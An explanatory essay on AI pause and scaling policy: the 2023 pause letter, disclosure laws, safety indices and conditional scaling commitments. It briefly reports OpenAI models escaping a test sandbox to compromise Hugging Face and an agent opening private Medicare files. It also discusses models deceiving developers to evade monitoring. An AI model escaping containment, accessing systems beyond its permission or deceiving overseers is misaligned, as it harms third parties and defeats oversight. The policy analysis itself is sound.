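# Continue or Pause: Whether AI Laboratories Should Keep Scaling Under Safety Commitments

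## The question, and the options between carrying on and stopping

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and since 2023 people have argued over whether those companies should keep making them more capable. One camp would let them continue if they publish what they do and keep their promises about safety, while the other would have them stop, for a time or indefinitely. Most proposals fall somewhere between these positions, and in 2026 some of the companies began to delay training runs and ask governments for limits, so it is harder than it once was to divide people into those who would pause and those who would continue.

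### How a frontier laboratory makes a model

A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its engineers design a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and then train it by searching for good parameter values.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing power. A program feeds the network a passage of text, code or other data, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so engineers train it on examples of good answers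 and then use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem or fixing software, a scorer rates the attempt, and the program makes highly rated behaviour more likely. After testing the model and adding safeguards, the company may release it or keep it for its own use.

Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into all this, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the pre-training of a standard language model there is a handy estimate:

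C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two calculations per parameter to predict each token and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

More compute has produced more capable models because prediction error falls along a surprisingly regular curve as compute grows. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that, with parameters and data in suitable proportion, the average error L fell roughly as C to the power −0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore cut the error by about 11 percent. Because L is a logarithm, that cut produces a larger proportional fall in perplexity, the exponential of L, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). When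 L falls from 2.5 to 2.23, perplexity falls from about 12 to about 9, as if the model were choosing among nine equally likely next tokens instead of twelve. Good prediction draws on grammar, facts and some reasoning, so lower error has tended to bring new abilities. A laboratory can use the curve to forecast its next model's error fairly well, but not to predict which abilities will appear or at what point.

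Anyone who wants to limit compute also has to account for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches last year's result with a third of the calculations, each calculation is worth three of the old ones. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Model size is a separate measure, since a smaller network trained on more data can use the same compute as a larger one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending, according to AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). He was not predicting a halt in capability, since he added that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.

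The last basic concept is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gave the classic version of the idea in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, an interview with Albergotti (2023). He argued that once machines do AI research better than people, very rapid further improvement should follow, including ways to get the same ability from far less hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive described the early part of that loop as already happening. Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation. If he is right, the time between noticing a danger and having to act on it is getting shorter.

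### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to have independent review before training and to limit the growth of compute. The signatories replied that this point had arrived.

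Those calling for the six-month pause had a programme for it. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and any system that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Research would turn towards making existing systems more accurate, more robust and easier to interpret. Governments would start building regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, setting liability for harm and paying for safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff conceded that this would take longer than six months. They mainly hoped that companies racing one another would use the break to coordinate. They cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for research. They also stressed that other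 AI research, and products already on the market, could carry on.

More than a thousand people signed at the outset and more than 30,000 within six months. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the list. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign, according to Communications of the ACM. The text had leaked before its planned publication, and pranksters added the names of some people who had never signed.

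Altman replied in April at an event at MIT, where SiliconANGLE (2023) reported him saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Business Insider noted that he agreed with parts of its thrust and pointed out that OpenAI had held GPT-4 for more than six months between the end of training and release. He also denied that GPT-5 was in training. In May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to begin training it within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Two weeks after the hearing he signed a one-sentence statement, which Fortune (2023) printed in full, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for a pause.

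His complaint about nuance had some merit. The institute set two different limits, writing "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter and "larger than GPT-4" in its answers to questions. It proposed training compute as a proxy for power, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so an outsider could not have said what the limit was. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

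Mitchell's larger objection was to the letter's priorities. She published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Timnit Gebru founded, with Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, her co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of language models. They wrote that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and passed over what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without consent, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted a law requiring developers to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them responsible for their products' outputs. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that anyone could contain the technology, because language models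 cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how is widespread, and a compressed model can run on a laptop. They preferred product-safety rules for each application.

The institute answered that present and future harms both deserve work. This is true, but it doesn't address the critics' strongest point, that a halt to new training does nothing about systems already in use. The charge that loss of control belonged to science fiction has become harder to defend. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The point about containment holds for models of a given ability, which get cheaper to copy and run, but much less for the most advanced training runs, which only a few companies can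 afford.

Another objection to pausing in 2023, which Amodei still makes even though he now wants to slow down, is that nobody could have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. This weakens the case for the research half of the 2023 programme but hardly affects the other half, because a government could have started on a regulator or a register of computing clusters whatever the models were like.

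The six months ended with no pause. Companies kept improving their models, Google was developing its Gemini system, and in September Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo (2023) likened the letter's effect to a starting gun. Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make it respectable to voice the worry. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) and thought it had merely damaged its writers' standing with developers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed it, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to openness about its training data.

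Governments acted in the year after the letter. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from the companies and later issued an executive order on sharing test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit, and the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention anyway. Aguirre (2024), the institute's director, concludes in *The Pause Letter* that safety would have to come from outside the companies, because they had admitted the danger and still sped up.

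### Five options

Axios observed in August 2026 that the frontier companies had settled on the "more anodyne term" pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

Under *disclosure only*, a laboratory publishes specified information, such as test results, safety plans and serious incidents. The arrangement does not restrict what it can train or release. Any restraint would come from how customers, investors or legislators react to the information.

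An *if-then commitment* has the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". X is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. For example, X might be the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and Y might be protection against theft of the model. The laboratory may scale as fast as it likes while its models remain below the threshold.

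*Pacing* means slowing the growth of capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's account is close to this. He rules out a halt to training and asks that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Employees of the frontier companies asked for less in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberate pacing, which the world still "lacks" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 and pointed out that they had not asked for any change of speed now.

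A *pause* is a halt to a defined class of training, for a set time or until a condition is met. The class can be wide or narrow, and work outside it continues. The 2023 letter, for example, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

*Prohibition* is a ban on building systems above some level, with no date set for lifting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, said in 2023 that the pause letter asked for too little and that the halt should be indefinite. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last at least until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe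 and controllable.

Those two conditions are the minimum for lifting the ban, so even if both were met, it would stand until someone decided to lift it. The ban therefore differs from a pause with similarly demanding conditions, which would end once they were met.

| Option | What it restricts | What triggers the restriction | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Secrecy; training and release stay free | Nothing | Nothing to end | The laboratory |
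| If-then commitments | Further training, or release, of a model past a capability threshold without the matching safeguard | A test result at the threshold | The safeguard is in place | The laboratory, unless a law or contract gives the judgement to someone else |
| Pacing | The rate at which capability grows | A judgement that safety work is falling behind | A judgement that safety work has caught up | One laboratory for itself, several by agreement, or a government |
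| Pause | Every training run in a defined class | A decision to halt, with or without a failed test | The date passes or the condition is met | The laboratories together, one alone, or a government by moratorium |
| Prohibition | Building any system above a stated level | The ban comes into force | A separate decision to lift it | Governments, since no one else can bind every builder |

### Three hard cases

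On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained the next generation and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, but its smaller research runs continued. By the definitions, this is a pause on a narrow class of work, because large pre-training runs at one company stop completely until a set date and until a condition is met. The smaller experiments fall outside that class, much as work on weaker systems fell outside the 2023 letter. The narrow pause is part of a wider policy that is still pacing, because the experiments make up some of the lost time and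 the company's capability keeps growing.

In mid-2023, OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and Altman had said that it would not do so for months. For a while, this was close to what the signatories had asked for. But it was a gap in the schedule rather than a pause, because Altman attributed it to the work still to do before GPT-5 was ready, OpenAI had accepted no restriction, and nobody outside the company could check.

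A laboratory that trains a model but withholds it from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for more than half a year, belongs with the options for continuing, because the training has already happened. If the company withholds the model at its own discretion, the case falls under disclosure only, or under no option if the company publishes nothing. If a published threshold requires it to withhold the model, the case is an if-then commitment. Withholding protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from anyone who steals the model, or from a model that causes damage while still inside the company. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, which is a good reason to distinguish release from training. Amodei later proposed that companies assess risk before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release.

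A laboratory may have a policy of stopping if a model fails a certain test. This is an if-then commitment, and the laboratory is continuing as long as no model has failed. If a model fails and the laboratory does stop, it enters a pause that lasts until the safeguard is ready. People on both sides sometimes count such a policy as a pause already, which credits the laboratory with something it has only promised. Aguirre objects to the whole approach, arguing that companies experiment until their systems are manifestly dangerous and only then consider stopping, which he compares to braking when the front wheels are already over the cliff. His objection holds if the threshold is set at the point of danger, but a threshold set well below that point leaves room to stop, provided that the test can detect the dangerous ability in time.

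### What it means to tell a laboratory

People who say that laboratories should be told to pause, or told to keep their promises, may mean any of three things. One is a legal order from a legislature or regulator, which also binds rivals and lets an authority punish a breach. Governments have already restricted finished models this way. Fortune reported that in 2026 two Anthropic models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. These measures governed access to existing models and did not stop anyone from training new ones.

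A laboratory can also set requirements for itself through *its own commitments*. Anthropic did this in September 2026 when it committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Such a commitment can go further than any legislature is ready to go, and it can take effect immediately. But the company can usually change it, and it doesn't bind competitors. Amodei accepts this limit and has argued that only law will secure compliance across the industry.

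*Public or employee pressure* tells a laboratory what to do only in the loosest sense. The letters of 2023 and 2026, for example, did not oblige any company to do anything. Employees have more leverage than the public because a laboratory cannot train a model without them, but they too can only push the company to make a commitment or the government to pass a law. The same demand can therefore look radical or mild, depending on whether its author wants a company to act voluntarily or a state to compel every company. A six-month halt would stop the same training runs at a company either way, but the consequences for its rivals would be very different.

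Supporters of continued scaling argue that advanced AI could cure diseases and make the world much richer, that a halt by careful developers would let careless or authoritarian ones take the lead, and that safety researchers learn most from models that are close to being dangerous. They think safety commitments can keep the risk tolerable at each step while preserving these benefits.

Advocates of a pause argue that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to understand or control them, and that competing laboratories will weaken any promise that threatens their position. Because nobody can tell which training run will produce a dangerous model, they want the pause to begin before a test has shown danger and to bind every laboratory at once.

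## What transparency can and cannot secure

Disclosure is less demanding for a laboratory than the other options, and American states have begun to write it into law. Publishing a document does not by itself make a model safer. Supporters expect that someone competent will read it and be able to act on it, and that the laboratory will change course as a result. Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model gives novices only slight help in growing a dangerous virus. A virologist reading the report notices that the test skipped the hardest step. She tells a regulator or a large customer, who insists on a better test, and the laboratory holds the model back until it has run one.

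Transparency can change a laboratory's behavior only if every step from disclosure to outside pressure works. If a laboratory publishes nothing, outsiders must wait for a leak, a whistleblower or a victim to reveal a problem. If it publishes too little for an expert to check, a virologist reviewing its safety tests may suspect that one was weak but be unable to show it. If she can show it but nobody she tells has any power over the laboratory, the laboratory can ignore her. Even a laboratory that feels the pressure may decide that falling behind a rival would hurt it more than the criticism.

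Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers could see the retreat and criticize the "moving goalpost", but they could not prevent it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarized the finding by saying that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

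### What laboratories publish and what they keep

Most of what outsiders know comes from a few types of document. A *system card* accompanies a model's release and describes tests of the model's abilities and safeguards. A *safety framework* states which dangerous abilities the company will look for and how it will respond. A *risk report* assesses the danger from the company's models more broadly, and an *incident report* explains what went wrong in a particular case.

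These documents leave out a good deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers and found them most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the finished models, and the effects of that use. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but by 2025 it had stopped giving the figure. Without such figures, outsiders debating whether a laboratory should keep scaling cannot tell how fast it is doing so. OpenAI's decision to publish perplexity figures would fill part of the gap.

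Secrecy about data also makes test results harder to interpret. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a good score may reflect memorized answers rather than ability. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often described their tests in too little detail for others to repeat them.

The public hears little about unreleased models that a company already uses internally, or about tests that a model failed before release. A system card normally describes only the released version. If an earlier version failed a test and engineers retrained or shelved it, the failure may never be made public, though it could be the most useful thing for another safety team to know. Some of this secrecy is defensible, since publishing training recipes would help competitors and a detailed account of a failed biological test could help an attacker.

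### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two state laws make part of this voluntary practice mandatory. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

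The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, which is reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute of GPT-3, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

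| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | The same, with a description "in detail" |
| Report on a new model | Due by release; large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results | The same |
| Risk from internal use | Large developers send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months | The same |
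| Critical safety incident | Report to the state within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation against staff who handle safety risks | No provision |

Neither law requires developers to publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot confirm which models exceed the threshold that determines whether the law applies. California's Department of Technology has to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions each year. Developers must publish a report only when they release a model, so they never have to publish one for a model that fails its tests and stays inside the company. State officials may learn about such a model through the confidential summaries,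 but both states exempt those summaries from their public-records laws.

The laws give safety frameworks some force. A large developer risks a fine if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The company can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

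Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official stop a training run because it looks dangerous. The injunctions in SB 53 protect whistleblowers. The RAISE Act comes a little closer, because it bars large developers from developing a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. A developer that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the costs it owes.

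### A disclosure that came late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can act on a computer without step-by-step instructions, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August. The government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

The delay had two causes, which call for different remedies. Until August, OpenAI could not have reported the incident because its own monitoring had not revealed it, and no disclosure law fixes that. From August to September, the company knew about the incident but the government did not, so the people running the portal could not investigate the access unless they had noticed it themselves. A reporting deadline is meant to address this second cause.

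SB 53 was in force by then, but it probably did not require a report. Under the law, a critical safety incident must involve one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
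- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Opening private files meets none of these conditions unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way the last condition describes. Even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would ordinarily have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services, with no duty to tell Australia. OpenAI's timetable would have far exceeded the 72-hour limit in New York's RAISE Act, but that act was not yet in force and uses the same definition of a reportable incident. Legislators drew the definition narrowly to cover disasters and near-disasters. The Medicare case suggests that they left out smaller failures that people might learn from before a disaster.

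### What the indices measure

Two published indices are meant to provide competent review of what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will create "reputational pressure" on companies whose commercial incentives work against safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use. In 2025, seven companies submitted reports. The researchers assembled the evidence for six more, using an AI agent to help search and checking its findings by hand.

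The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent in 2024. This is discouraging for anyone relying on reputation to make companies disclose more. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies want to avoid a humiliating rank but see little to gain from a high one. The companies that took part in 2024 published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so asking works as long as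 companies choose to answer.

A company can also score well on this index without being safe. It earns the same point for publishing a cautious risk threshold as for a reckless one. IBM scored 95 for explaining how it builds and sells its model, but the score doesn't show whether that model is safer than Anthropic's.

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge companies' actual safety practices. For its summer 2026 assessment, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk testing to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas, on the American scale where an A is 4.0.

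| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

On existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities, no company did better than D+.

These grades depend largely on what the companies choose to disclose. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft because they rarely publish this. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Medicare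 incident or the attack on Hugging Face.

The institute that grades the companies also campaigns. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey. These two probably affect the scores very little, given the number of indicators and the independent reviewers, but readers who oppose the prohibition have some reason to look at the grades for each area instead of the overall ranking.

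### From transparency to binding rules

The argument for starting with transparency is that nobody yet knew enough to write better rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 developers could foresee models that might help someone make a biological weapon or might act autonomously in harmful ways, but did not know what form the danger would take, how best to test for it or what would reduce it. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to settle complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily.

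Amodei writes that with a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort may well go to items that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list at all. Anthropic had met this problem in its own safety framework. A company can amend its framework fairly quickly, but a legislature cannot amend a statute as quickly. A disclosure law does less damage if legislators guessed wrong, and the disclosures provide evidence for a more precise law later. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois for these reasons.

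I find the Hayekian half of this more persuasive than the other half.

The Collingridge dilemma is equally a reason not to wait, because a technology can become hard to control while legislators are still collecting evidence about it. A transparency law makes sense as a first step only if a second law follows in time, and Amodei himself worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology.

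His essay of 10 June 2026 argues that it is time for the second law. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them. He expects that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come shortly after.

He proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. This would fix two weaknesses, because competent outsiders would examine the model and the government could act on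 their findings. As the essay describes it, though, this power covers only deployment, so the government might still be unable to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

Some critics think binding rules would still come too early. Frazier (2026) agrees with much of the earlier Amodei essay he responds to in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, but he objects that legislators regulate without evidence. He cites proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to an AI. These reminders might just teach people to ignore notifications. He wants laws to include expiry dates and to fund research into whether they work.

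Frazier would still allow intervention against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", so his disagreement with the June proposal may be mainly about what counts as proof. The evidence is strong for cyberattacks, but Amodei offers a forecast for biological weapons and loss of control, so the charge of haste is stronger for those two risks. Amodei's own experience with fixed lists also weakens his case, because a statute that names four dangers may miss a fifth. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the duty to test into the statute and letting a regulator update the tests.

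Another objection is that strict rules would protect the companies already at the top. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour incumbents, and he notes that startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A compute threshold would spare most small companies, but it would catch newcomers trying to reach the frontier, the competitors incumbents have most reason to fear. Charging for tests in proportion to revenue would ease the burden without weakening the standard.

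The government could also use a power to block releases to punish a company that has displeased it. Amodei wants the law to confine the power to the four dangers and to guard against political favouritism, though he does not explain how in his essay.

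## Commitments that make further scaling conditional

If-then commitments appeal mostly because people who disagree about whether today's models are dangerous can still agree on what a laboratory should do if a dangerous one appears. A researcher who expects a dangerous model in two years and another who expects one in forty can sign the same promise to stop, and the second gives up very little by signing.

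Anthropic says that in September 2023 it became the first major AI company to publish a policy built on such commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026.

### From a named danger to a stop

A laboratory starts by naming the risks it wants to guard against. Anthropic (2023) named two sources of catastrophe: people misusing a model, for instance to make biological weapons, and a model acting on its own in ways nobody intended. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model.

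The laboratory then has to say how much of the ability is too much. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It put Claude 2 at ASL-2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much to the risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it scored 50 percent on a list of tasks involving copying itself and surviving unaided, or if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Testers can check whether a model scored 50 percent, but they could honestly disagree about what counts as "substantially", and this caused trouble later.

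Anthropic counted a model as having an ability if engineers could bring it out with extra work that cost less than 1 percent as much as training the model. Refusals did not count in a model's favour at this stage, because a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing requests within that budget.

Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would have security good enough that criminals and hacker groups would be unlikely to steal the weights, and even a state would find stealing them expensive. It also promised not to deploy such a model until world-class experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and failed to get seriously useful help from it.

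If a test raised the alarm and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate, and what it did next would depend on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near ASL-3, Anthropic would write a new test, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay stopped until the security measures were in place.
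- If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The first case on the list, a false alarm, gave the company a lot of discretion. Some such provision is sensible, since a bad test should not halt a company forever, but this one let the people who wanted to continue decide whether the alarm had been false.

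### How a model can cross a threshold between tests

Testing takes time and training continues during it, so a laboratory needs tests that give early warning. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It designed its tests to trigger below the capability level it was worried about, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer.

Suppose that a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. (In reality nobody would know this figure.) With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers from 1 × 10²⁶ upwards. The worst luck is to test at 0.99 × 10²⁶, just before the alarm would have gone off, and find nothing. The next test comes at four times that, 3.96 × 10²⁶, and triggers. The danger is still about 1.5 times further on, which is just the buffer divided by the interval:

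6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

If the chips add 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute a day, the staff have about 20 days to analyse the result before training reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI (2023) planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. With the same buffer, that would have left a factor of three in effective compute between the test and the dangerous level.

If the test is less sensitive than its designers thought, and the real buffer is a factor of two, the alarm still goes off from 1 × 10²⁶, but the danger begins at 2 × 10²⁶. The unlucky laboratory tests at 0.99 × 10²⁶, finds nothing, and tests again at 3.96 × 10²⁶. By then its model has been dangerous for almost 20 days, even though the laboratory followed its testing schedule exactly.

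The buffer can turn out smaller than planned for several reasons. A half-trained model has not had its later fine-tuning, so it may fail a task that the finished model could do. A model trained to be harmless may refuse a task that it could do. Anthropic tracked effective compute by a general measure, the model's error in predicting text, which may change smoothly even when a particular ability appears suddenly. Better tools can also make a model much more capable without changing that error, which is presumably why Anthropic also promised to test every three months regardless of compute.

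Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024, after thirteen months, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months because frequent deadlines were crowding out better tests. Both reasons are believable. But the buffer had let outsiders use simple arithmetic to check Anthropic's claim that it would stop in time, and Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates.

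### The dispute of 2023

The idea came from ARC Evals, a non-profit group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR. In September 2023 it proposed that each developer say which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improved. ARC Evals hoped to attract people who wanted a moratorium as well as people who thought catastrophic abilities were too far off to worry about. The proposal also allowed a company to keep scaling past its own limit if rivals' scaling was creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, as long as it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe.

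Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in October that such policies were "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask laboratories to adopt that condition now. Companies would find it easier to promise a future stop than to stop today, and governments could then turn the promises into law. His case depends on laboratories being able to detect a dangerous ability in time, which he thought they could do even though nobody could yet verify that a capable model had safe goals.

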